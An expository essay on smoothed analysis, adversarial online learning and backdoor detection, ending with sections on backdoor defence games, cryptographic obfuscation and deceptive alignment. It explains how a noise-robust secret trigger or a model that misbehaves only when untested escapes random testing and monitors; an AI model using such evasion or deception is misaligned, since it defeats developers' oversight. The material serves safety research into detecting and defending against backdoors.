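In a bandit problem, one of Appel and Kosoy's special cases, the learner gets information about an option by trying it. If the newcomer has never bought from a third orchard and thinks its papayas might be lethal, she must stay away under a strict worst-case rule, and she may never learn that they are delicious. To keep her regret low over many rounds, she may have to try them. Whether that is safe depends on what she already knew about the orchard, and the regret bound doesn't provide that knowledge.

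## Smoothed analysis: worst-case inputs with random noise

Smoothed analysis lets an adversary choose any input, adds slight random noise that the adversary can't control, and measures the resulting average performance. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why some algorithms with very poor worst-case performance work well in practice.

### A bad interval one millionth wide

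Suppose an algorithm's input is a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm takes 1,000,000 steps if the number falls in one particular interval of width one millionth, and 1 step otherwise. Let T(x) be its running time on input x. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compare three measures of running time:

| Measure | Definition | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | maxₓ T(x) | 1,000,000 |
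| Average case | E_r T(r) | about 2 |
| Smoothed | maxₓ E_r T(x + σ‖x‖r) | about 101 |

The symbol r stands for a random input in the average-case row and for random noise in the smoothed row, where σ sets the size of the noise. Multiplying by ‖x‖, the length of the input, keeps the noise in proportion to the input.

The figure of 101 is for a simpler kind of noise, which moves the input by up to 0.005 in either direction, with every shift equally likely. The adversary does best by aiming at the bad interval, which she hits with probability 0.000001/0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Those hits add 100 steps to the expected total, and all other inputs add about 1.

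With noise of width w, the smoothed cost is about 1 + 1/w, which is 11 for a width of 0.1 and 1,001 for 0.001. If the width is one millionth, the adversary can keep the input inside the bad interval, so the cost is 1,000,000 again.

The definition takes the maximum over inputs of the average over noise, so the adversary must choose her input before the noise is drawn. The saboteur who had to name her input before training started faced the same constraint.

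### The puzzle of the simplex method

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a farmer's cart holds 4 crates, and she has only 3 crates of papayas but plenty of limes. A crate of papayas earns $3 and a crate of limes $2. If she takes x crates of papayas and y of limes, she wants to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

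The allowed plans fill a four-sided region, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner. Here it can go from an empty cart to 3 crates of papayas, worth $9, and then add a crate of limes to reach $11. When several neighbours are better, a pivot rule determines which one the method moves to.

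In practice, the number of moves the simplex method makes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025). But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found contrived linear programs on which it grows exponentially.

The region where 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4 is a small example. Its corners, from lowest to highest, are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). A single move up the left side from (0, 0) maximises y, but a rule that changes x whenever doing so increases y visits all four corners. With d variables, the same construction has a route that climbs through all 2ᵈ corners, which is about 10¹⁵ corners for 50 variables. For almost every major pivot rule, researchers have since found inputs that make it take exponentially many steps.

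The ellipsoid method was the first linear programming algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee, but it is much slower than the simplex method in practice. Roughgarden's review *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* points out that anyone who chose between them by their worst cases would pick the slower one. In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists proved that the simplex method is fast on average for various kinds of random linear programs, but real programs have a structure that random ones lack, so these results don't explain its speed in practice.

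Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method's smoothed running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. The allowed solutions to a linear program with many variables form a many-sided solid, whose shadow on a flat surface is a polygon. Their pivot rule moves the method along the edge of this polygon, so the number of moves can't exceed the number of corners.

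A full trip around a polygon turns through 360 degrees, so if every corner turned by at least one degree, there could be at most 360 corners. The shadows of the contrived programs can have far more because most of their corners are almost flat. Noise makes most corners of the shadow noticeably sharper. The full proof is much more involved, partly because there are several ways to measure angles in many dimensions.

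The original bound was polynomial but enormous. For d variables and n limits, it grew as

σ⁻³⁰ × d⁵⁵ × n⁸⁶.

With 10 variables and 100 limits, the last two factors alone come to 10²²⁷. Bach and Huiberts have reduced the part that depends on the noise to

σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4).

Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies the original bound by 10⁶⁰; the previous best bound, from 2023, by 1,000; and Bach and Huiberts's bound by 10. Earlier proofs relied on noise in the program to keep the shadow from falling at an awkward angle. Bach and Huiberts let the algorithm choose the angle partly at random, so their proof relies less on the noise.

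They also proved that the exponent −1/2 is the best possible for any pivot rule, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses extremely large linear programs, with about 10²⁶ constraints for σ = 0.01 and 10 variables.

### Whether noise explains the practice

In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), Bach, Black and colleagues, including Huiberts, accept these theorems but doubt that they explain why the simplex method is fast. In most real linear programs, fewer than one coefficient in a thousand is nonzero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Smoothed analysis adds noise to every coefficient, so none stays zero.

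Spielman and Teng suggested adding noise only to the nonzero coefficients. Bach and colleagues show that this doesn't always help. Klee and Minty's construction still works if the quarters in it are replaced by other, possibly unequal, values between 0 and 1/2, so small noise in the quarters leaves the long route intact for at least one well-known pivot rule.

The theory also conflicts with practical advice. Its guarantees improve as the noise grows, while software manuals tell users to enter coefficients as precisely as they can, because rounding can make the solver slower.

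Real coefficients may also depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys. One limit in PILOT4, a standard test program, has coefficients that look arbitrary, such as −15.79081 and −8.598819. If each of these changes at random by as little as 0.1%, the original solution misses the limit by an average of 150% of the required amount. Bach and colleagues infer that the numbers are accurate and related.

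For their alternative, they read textbooks, source code and manuals and interviewed developers to learn how people write and use the software, and only then chose their assumptions. They proved that a simplex method with common features of real solvers, including small random changes to the constraint limits and tolerance for tiny constraint violations, takes polynomial time on average. Here the solver adds the noise, so nobody has to assume that the data contain it.

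This criticism seems right to me as a point about explanation, though it doesn't affect the theorems. A smoothed guarantee protects a user only if the inputs actually contain the kind of noise the theorem assumes.

### Learning a threshold against an opponent

Noise can also determine whether learning is possible. The Hedge algorithm keeps regret low against any opponent when there are finitely many experts, but its bound is useless when there are infinitely many.

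Suppose softness runs from 0 to 1 and a papaya is tasty if its softness exceeds a threshold a, which the learner doesn't know. An opponent shows the learner a papaya of softness 0.5. If the learner answers "tasty", she says it isn't, which means a is at least 0.5, and shows 0.75 next. If the learner answers "not tasty", she says it is, and shows 0.25 next. By halving the remaining range each time, she can make the learner wrong in every round while some threshold still fits all her labels. A learner that answers at random will still be wrong half the time if she picks the labels by tossing a coin.

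A PAC learner could handle this same class with 761 examples. Its VC dimension is 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force while some rule in the class remains perfect.

The opponent needs extraordinary precision, however. After 50 rounds, the remaining range is about 10⁻¹⁵ wide. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, let her choose each softness and label but then add uniform noise of width γ to the softness. They prove that some learner's expected regret over T rounds is at most

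2 + √(2T × (4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For 10,000 rounds and noise of width 0.01, the bound is about 912, or 9% of the rounds. For a million rounds, it falls to about 1% of the rounds. The amount of noise has little effect on the bound. With a width of 10⁻¹², ten billion times narrower, the bound for 10,000 rounds rises only to about 1,138.

The proof divides the line into bins so small that two noisy inputs will probably never share one. The learner then needs only one threshold per bin. This gives it a finite list of experts, so a method like Hedge works.

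Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend this to every class with a finite VC dimension. In their version, the opponent chooses a distribution in each round, and chance draws the input from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, which means that for every set A of inputs,

Pr(A) ≤ U(A)/σ,

where U(A) is the probability of A when all inputs are equally likely. With σ = 1/2, no input can become more than twice as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution. A small σ gives the opponent more freedom, and σ = 1 gives her none.

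She may look at all previous inputs and answers before choosing her next distribution. Even so, for a class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret of about

√(T × d × ln(T/(dσ))) + d × ln(T/(dσ)),

up to further logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can do much better. Since σ appears only inside a logarithm, cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the main term by about 15% for a threshold rule over 10,000 rounds.

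The proof compares the opponent's inputs with uniform ones to show that she has limited ability to coordinate them across rounds, even if she reacts to everything. If we draw papayas uniformly and keep each with a probability that depends on how much her distribution favours it, we keep one draw in 1/σ on average, and the first one we keep has exactly the distribution she chose. With σ = 0.01, the chance of keeping none of 2,000 draws is about 2 in a billion. Her papayas therefore almost always belong to a larger set of uniform draws that she couldn't influence. Few of those draws fall in a narrow region fixed in advance, so few of her papayas can fall there.

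Some online problems stay hard even when the inputs are spread out. Suppose a doctor must immediately assign each new patient to one of two groups, keeping the groups balanced on n measurements. If an unrestricted opponent chooses the patients, the imbalance after T patients can grow as √(T/n). Haghtalab and colleagues show that it can still grow this fast when σ is about 1/(20n²T²). They get much slower growth by also requiring that the distributions favour no direction over any other.

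### Competing only with rules that survive noise

Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find a good rule in a reasonable time. If some halfspace labels all the examples correctly, linear programming can find one, because each example is a linear constraint on the weights. In agnostic learning there may be no such halfspace, so the algorithm has to choose which examples to get wrong. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 errors from 1,000 examples.

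Theorists have evidence that no efficient algorithm can agnostically learn halfspaces on all distributions. They can construct examples in which any rule nearly as good as the best halfspace would reveal the answer to another problem, one they believe no fast algorithm can solve. An efficient agnostic learner that worked on all distributions would solve that problem too. This is stronger evidence of hardness than a huge number of choices, since a clever algorithm may avoid checking them all.

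Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, avoid this difficulty by lowering the standard. The learner has to come within ε of

min over f in the class of Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y],

where y is the correct label of x and z is random noise from a normal distribution. The learner trains on the original data and receives its score on the original data. Noise affects only the rules it competes with.

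Suppose a softness threshold of 0.6 labels every papaya correctly, but half of all papayas lie very close to 0.6. Noise moves these to the wrong side about half the time, so the threshold's noisy error is about 25%. The learner is then allowed to mislabel about a quarter of all papayas, even though a perfect rule exists. If no papaya were near the threshold, the noisy error would be close to zero, and the learner would have to label almost every papaya correctly.

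Hard examples for agnostic learning depend on such fine distinctions. Roughly, noise blurs a sharp boundary, and a fairly simple polynomial, which an algorithm can fit efficiently, can approximate the blurred version. The method works for rules that depend on only a few directions in the data and whose boundaries aren't too convoluted, such as a halfspace or an intersection of several.

Learning one halfspace with d features is efficient only for fixed ε and σ, because the running time is d raised to a power that grows as either shrinks. If that power were 10, 100 features would mean 10²⁰ steps. The inputs also can't be too large, because an adversary who could multiply every input by a billion would make the same noise negligible and bring back the original problem.

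Noise helps in a different way when a learner sees only positive examples. Suppose a grower sends the newcomer only tasty papayas. The rule that calls every papaya tasty fits these examples perfectly, so low training error is not enough to identify a good rule. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) recall that even halfspaces with two features cannot be learned from positive examples alone in the worst case.

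Lee and colleagues also give the learner unlabelled examples from a reference distribution D, such as papayas from a wholesale market. The actual distribution, D*, may differ from D, but for every set S it must satisfy

D*(S) ≤ D(S)^(1/q) / σ

for known values of σ and q. If q is 1 and half of the market's papayas come from D* while the rest are irrelevant, this holds with σ = 1/2. A mistake that affects 0.5% of market papayas can then affect at most 1% of the papayas the newcomer cares about.

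Under this assumption, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable. The number of examples needed grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2q). For an error ε of 5% and σ = 1/2, this is 1,600 examples per unit of VC dimension when q is 1, and about 2.6 million when q is 2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This looks useful for safety, since developers have many more examples of acceptable behaviour than of disasters. But D must give some probability to every kind of case that matters under D*. If a dangerous situation occurs in use but never in the reference data, the assumption is false.

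### Who would supply the noise

A measured softness of 0.62 may really be 0.621, so it is natural to assume some noise. A prompt to a language model has no comparable margin of error, because even the smallest change, replacing one character, can turn "now" into "not". People phrase the same request in many ways, which provides some variation, but an attacker can paste the same text every time.

Smoothness relative to a uniform distribution doesn't help much either. Ordinary English makes up a tiny fraction of all 100-letter strings. If σ had to be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to allow for this, the regret bound would still be fairly useful, because ln(1/σ) would be only about 230. But U(A)/σ, the limit on how often inputs land in a bad set A, would be useless unless U(A) was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

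Past traffic would be a better reference distribution. A developer could assume that no kind of prompt will become more than ten times as common as it was last month. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but it excludes an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

Developers could add the noise, as linear programming solvers do when they slightly change a problem's limits. If the program in the first example drew its own noise after receiving each input, an adversary could hit the bad interval only once in 10,000 tries on average. The equivalent for a chatbot might be to reword each prompt at random before the model reads it. The rewording would have to vary enough to disrupt an attack while keeping the meaning, which is hard for some requests. For example, changing one digit in a question about a drug dose could cause harm.

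The adversary could also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the target, she has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. This hardly matters for running time, because the smoothed average of 101 steps already includes the rare run of 1,000,000 steps, and a user who waits for that run loses some time. But a low average may not be very reassuring if the rare event is an AI disabling its own monitoring.

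### Failures that noise doesn't remove

An algorithm can have a good smoothed guarantee only if bad inputs are rare in every small neighbourhood. Suppose the interval of inputs that take 1,000,000 steps were 0.02 wide instead of a millionth. An adversary could choose the input at its middle, and noise of width 0.01 would never move that input out of the interval. The smoothed running time would then be 1,000,000 steps, the same as the worst case.

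A deceptive model's failures could fill a region in this way. If the model misbehaves whenever nobody is testing it, rewording a request won't help, because the reworded request still isn't a test. Ordinary testing can find a broad failure when the tests reach the region, but here they can't, because the region contains only inputs that aren't tests.

An intelligent opponent can also design a narrow failure to withstand noise. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input contains a secret string of 12 letters, and the developer's noise changes each letter with probability 5%. The string arrives intact 54% of the time. If any 9 of the 12 letters are enough to trigger the failure, the trigger works 99.8% of the time. It is still almost impossible to find by chance, because only about one random 12-letter string in 27 billion would set off the failure.

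With this trigger, the model's average failure rate over random strings is tiny, but its failure rate under noise around the secret string is close to 1. The smoothed failure rate is therefore also close to 1, because smoothed analysis takes the maximum over all starting points. A tester who samples random strings or adds noise only to ordinary prompts would miss the failure.

Random noise doesn't protect against an opponent who acts after it is added. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* gives the example of finding a hidden group of people who all know each other. Among 10,000 people, each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2, except that a randomly chosen 1,000 all know each other. Most people have about 5,000 acquaintances, but members of the group have about 5,500, so a simple algorithm can find them by picking the 1,000 people with the most acquaintances.

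An adversary who can delete links between acquaintances, but never between two members of the group, can still make the algorithm fail, even though her deletions seem only to make the group stand out more. If she deletes about 600 links between each member and outsiders, members have slightly fewer acquaintances than everyone else, and the algorithm fails because it relied on a side effect of the random process. Researchers study such semi-random models, in which a restricted adversary changes a randomly generated input, to find algorithms that don't depend on such side effects.

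### Random and worst-case changes to weights

Noise can also affect a model's weights. Developers often round the weights to save memory, and further training changes them. One could define a smoothed guarantee for models by letting an adversary choose the weights, adding random noise to them, and averaging the failure rate over the noise.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that when random noise is added to a large language model's weights, performance stays nearly constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapses. Larger models tolerate more noise. However, even small changes in the worst directions do serious damage, and fine-tuning with harmful intent moves a model in nearly those directions.

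When a model has many weights, a random change to them can raise the loss far less than the worst change of the same length. In a model with n weights, a random change of length 1 typically moves the weights only about 1/√n in any one direction chosen beforehand, which is about 1/31,600 for a billion weights. Suppose the billion-weight model's loss rises by 1,000,000 × s² when the weights move a distance s in one bad direction, and doesn't change in any other. A random change of length 1 then raises the loss by 0.001 on average, while a change of the same length in the bad direction raises it by 1,000,000. A developer could test thousands of random changes without discovering the bad direction.

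Tolerance of random noise is useful when the changes to a model's weights are random, and rounding them may be close enough to random. It gives little assurance against someone who can edit the weights deliberately. It could even make a harmful trait harder to remove, because if a model's useful abilities survive random changes, a habit of deceiving people that training has established just as firmly probably would too.

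Adding noise to the weights also samples only models close to one trained model. Training with a different seed can produce a model far from it, so averaging over noisy copies of one model cannot replace averaging over training runs.

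## Models chosen by an adversary

The strictest guarantee over models covers every possible setting of the weights, so the safety method has to work even if an attacker chooses them. This goes beyond Christiano's standard, which covers only plausible results of training. But the stricter guarantee is easier to study mathematically, because it doesn't require specifying which models training tends to produce.

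An adversary can choose the model whenever one party trains it for another. Suppose a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but this won't reveal a backdoor, a change that alters the model's behaviour on a particular trigger and almost nowhere else. If the firm planted one, it could charge applicants to learn which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find certain backdoors by inspecting the model, even with access to all its weights.

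Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved without relying on cryptography that it is hard to detect triggers that work on any input, such as a sticker that changes the label of every photograph it appears in. When the trigger's values come from a fixed finite list, deciding whether a network has such a trigger is harder in the worst case than Le and Cao's verification task, which is to prove that no image near a given one gets a different label. Even a detector that could instantly solve any instance of their task would have to solve too many of them, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. But Wurm notes that a problem this hard can still have easy instances, so the theorem doesn't show that backdoors are hard to find in typical networks.

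### The detection game

A defender who can recognise a backdoor's trigger when it arrives may not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task of recognising triggers as a game. The models come from a fixed class and answer yes or no, and the attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

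| Step | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | An input distribution D and an original model f from the class |
| 2 | Chance | A trigger x*, drawn from D |
| 3 | Attacker, who now knows x* | An altered model f* from the class, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D |
| 4 | Chance | Whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x* |
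| 5 | Defender | Accept or reject |

The defender sees the full description of the model he received, the input, the model's output, and ε. He can also draw more inputs from D and run the model on them, but he never sees the other model. He wins if he accepts the original model or rejects the altered one. He also wins if he receives an altered model that breaks the rules in step 3, even if he accepts it. A defender who always accepts wins at least half the time, so reaching 50% confidence doesn't require any ability to detect alterations.

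The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method guarantees that

min over D and f of E over x* of [min over f* of Pr(defender wins)] ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a worst case over the distribution, the original model f and the altered model f*, but an average case over the trigger. The attacker must choose f before she knows the trigger but can fit f* to it, so she resembles both the saboteur who chose an input before training and the one who chose it after.

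### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, she could take two models that agree on almost every input and pick an input on which they differ. No one could tell from the models themselves which one had been altered.

A random trigger doesn't help the defender if the attacker learns it before choosing the original model. Christiano and colleagues show this with an attacker who removes a backdoor instead of adding one. In a version of their example, each model in the class reads a six-digit code and answers "open" for exactly one of the million codes. Suppose the trigger is 314159. The attacker picks the model that opens for 314159 as her original and a model that opens for some other random code as her altered version. The two models differ on only two of the million codes. Whichever model the defender gets, it opens for a random code, and the code he gets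 with it is unrelated and almost certainly doesn't open it, so no method can do better than a coin toss.

In the actual game, the attacker has to choose the original model before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose the original opens for 271828 and the trigger is 314159. The only model in the class that answers differently from the original on the trigger is the one that opens for 314159. The defender can therefore reject whenever the model opens for the code he received, and he will win 999,999 times in a million.

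### A vote among retrained models

If the defender has unlimited computing time, his best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where d is the class's VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The full proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below 1/2. VC dimension, which determines how many examples a learner needs, therefore also determines how small a change a defender can catch.

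A class with d = 11 and ε = 0.01 shows why the defender can't do better than the upper limit. The attacker picks 11 kinds of papaya that the class can label in every possible way. Ten are rare, each making up 1% of inputs, and the other makes up 90%. She labels the rare kinds by tossing coins. If the trigger is a rare kind, she flips its label. Coin tosses are just as likely to produce the new labels as the old ones, so the defender can only guess. If the trigger is the common kind, flipping its label would change 90% of inputs, which the rules forbid, so the defender should accept. He wins at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time.

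For the lower limit, the defender runs the model he received on random inputs, trains a new model on its outputs, and runs the new model on the input he received. He repeats this many times with fresh random samples. If most of the new models disagree with the original model on the input he received, he rejects that input.

Suppose d = 10, ε = 0.00001, and each new model learns from 20,000 examples. By a classical theorem, some learning method then wrongly predicts the answer to another random input at most about 0.05% of the time.

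When the defender has received the original model, he loses only if at least half of the new models are wrong about his input. The new models have an average error rate of 0.05%, so this can happen for at most 0.1% of inputs.

If the defender received the altered model, he wants the new models to give the original's answer on the trigger. A new model can fail because its sample included an input on which the attacker changed the answer, or because it made an ordinary prediction error. The first has a probability of at most 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20%. For half of the votes to be wrong, one of these causes must make at least a quarter of the votes wrong. The samples are independent, so with 2,000 votes the chance that altered answers do this is below 0.005%. The chance that prediction errors do is at most 0.2%. Averaged over the two models he might have received, the defender wins about 99.8% of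 the time.

The proof relies on the trigger being random. The 0.05% error rate is an average over inputs, and it applies to the trigger because the trigger is drawn at random from the same distribution. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the learning method gets wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that needs only one draw. The defender picks a model at random from those similar to the one he received, with a probability that falls exponentially as its disagreement with the received model grows. He rejects if the two models give different answers on his input. Changing f to f* hardly affects which models count as similar. With their setting, no model's probability rises by more than a factor of about 7.4. If 0.1% of the draws around the original would be wrong about the trigger, at most 0.74% of the draws around the altered model would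 be. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they think this approach is more promising in practice. A developer could approximate it by adding random noise to the weights, which would take much less compute than training hundreds of new models.

### How rare the altered behaviour must be

For a neural network, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of weights, so a billion is a modest figure for a language model. With d = 10⁹, the limits are:

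| ε | Best possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | about 50% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | between 50% and 95% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | between 85% and 99.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | between 98.5% and 99.95% |

The theorem guarantees 90% confidence only when ε is below about 7 × 10⁻¹², or one input in 150 billion. A service that handled a billion requests a day would receive an input that rare about once every five months.

A deceptive model's bad behaviour might be this rare on the training distribution. The Alignment Research Center argues in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that if ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive model and the intended one would often disagree during training, and training would remove the deception. The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

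The constant in that proportion matters a lot. With 100 billion examples, a model that differs from the intended one on more than about 10⁻¹¹ of inputs will probably differ at least once during training. For anything rarer, the theorem guarantees at least 85%. With only a billion examples, a difference of 10⁻⁹ could easily never appear in training, and at that rate the defender can do no better than guess. The argument also requires training to penalise the difference when it appears, which it won't do if the grader can't tell a good answer from a deceptive one. But neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, and a defence based on retraining would share this advantage.

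### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in the voting proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders that must run in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below a threshold that shrinks at most polynomially.

If a fast algorithm can PAC learn a class, that class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the algorithm in the vote. Halfspaces are an example, since all the answers come from a halfspace and linear programming can find a halfspace that fits them.

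Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. If a class consists of random functions, any two almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker then has no altered model that satisfies the rules, so the defender can accept everything. Yet no fast algorithm can learn the class, because its functions have no pattern. This example is contrived, and Christiano and colleagues don't know of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

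The result for general programs is much worse for the defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logical operations that can express essentially whatever neural networks can. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, and nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started from.

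In their proof, the original circuit computes a function whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, she builds a version with a damaged key, which gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger. She writes in the wrong answer there, and obfuscation hides that she has treated this input differently. To catch her, the defender would have to tell the wrong answer from the right one, and without the full key each looks like a coin toss.

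The altered circuit differs from the original on a single input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always catch it. If a million bits can describe any circuit in the class and each input has 100 bits, then the VC dimension is at most a million, ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the unlimited defender loses with probability below 2 × 10⁻²³. As the circuits grow, however, a fast defender can do only negligibly better than a coin toss. The model contains enough information to expose the backdoor, but extracting it would take too long.

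If these cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast method can protect against every setting of the weights using only the model and its answers to sample inputs. A more useful guarantee has to cover fewer models, assume more about the data, or require that the defender have more information.

### Using the way a model reaches its answer

Decision trees are a smaller class that takes very little computation to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and follows the results to a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, each new test halves the share of inputs that take that path, so a leaf that comes after k different tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs.

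The defender rejects if the input he received leads to a very small leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, he wants 99% confidence, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. He counts a leaf as small if at most 10⁻⁵ of inputs reach it, which means the path to it includes at least 17 different questions. In the original tree, at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1% of inputs reach small leaves, so he rarely rejects the original.

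Because the trigger is random, it also has at least a 99% chance of reaching a large leaf in the original tree. If it reached a large leaf in the altered tree too, more than 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ of all inputs would reach both leaves, and the two trees would disagree on every one of them. The rules don't allow that much disagreement, so the trigger must reach a small leaf in the altered tree, and the defender rejects.

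This takes one run of the tree and no retraining. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the model reached its answer. They hope similar defences exist for other classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows how a simple attempt can fail.

Suppose an alarm should ring when the last two of 20 switches are on. An attacker makes it also ring when the first 19 are on and the last is off, which is one setting in about a million. If she adds this as a separate condition, part of the alarm's formula becomes active only when the first 19 switches are all on. This happens in about one in 524,000 random settings, so a defender who looks for rarely active parts can easily spot it. But she can rewrite the formula so that every operation receives every combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, and the defender will then find nothing. He might succeed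 if he first simplified the formula, but nobody has shown how to do this in general.

Experiments with language models have also had uneven results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested methods for flagging unusual inputs on fairly simple tasks with simple triggers. The detectors sometimes separated normal from anomalous inputs very well, but not consistently, and it's unclear how reliable such methods would be in realistic settings.

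### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also make assumptions about the task instead of the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program that adds numbers, with wraparound like the hours on a clock, but is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Three calls with a 15% error rate give a wrong answer at most 45% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

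They extend this idea to tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no features. The model can be arbitrary and malicious as long as it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few samples. The attacker may even choose the input where she wants the model to fail. This reverses the detection game, where she controls the data distribution and the trigger is chosen at random.

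The guarantee depends on knowing something about the task's structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every distribution. Addition, for example, has an exact rule for rebuilding one answer from others. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for chatbot requests, so this approach currently suits simple prediction tasks better than judging whether an AI will deceive people.

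### Whether training obfuscates

How much the circuit theorem matters for ordinary models depends on whether training hides things as well as an obfuscator does. It would be surprising if gradient descent built a cryptographic obfuscator by accident, since researchers can't yet build a practical one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that indistinguishability obfuscation rests on well-founded assumptions but remains far too inefficient to use.

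Training on examples also seems to be a poor way to install a cryptographic backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, so an attacker can't install a trigger that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn to recognise the trigger too.

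Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and a matching set of ordinary lists, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. Under a hard rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were right about half the time. The attacker's models there had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

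This is good evidence that attackers who control only the labels don't get the protection of obfuscation. It is weaker evidence about deception that arises during ordinary training, because Kaneko's defender needs representative examples of the trigger with correct labels, which a developer who suspects a model of deception doesn't have.

Even without cryptography, trained models could be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center points out that most trained networks remain largely opaque to the researchers who study them, so it would treat obfuscation as a possible problem in practice. Hard-to-find behaviour can even appear when nobody intends it. In the restricted class of deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, honestly trained models have pairs of different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can find these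 pairs. This shows that honest training doesn't guarantee that developers can find everything a model might do, though the pairs themselves aren't deception.

### Deceptive models as backdoors

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly when an input indicates that training is over. In the analogy, that input is the trigger, f is the cooperative model that developers wanted, and f* is the deceptive one. The two models behave alike on nearly all training inputs, and developers can run a monitor on each new input, as the defender does in the game.

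The analogy fits less well on the attacker's side. Nobody deliberately inserts the deception, and Hilton, in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, describes the adversary as a worst-case assumption about the training process. The game's attacker is also weaker than the threat she represents, because she must accept a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training.

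The voting defence relies heavily on that restriction. Its new models avoid the backdoor because their random samples probably miss the few inputs the attacker changed. If a deceptive model arose because ordinary training favours deception, training more models in a similar way could produce the same deception. The new models would then all agree with the suspect model on the trigger, and the defender would accept it. The Alignment Research Center has a similar worry about other defences that replace a strange model with a more normal one, because such methods may favour deceptive strategies.

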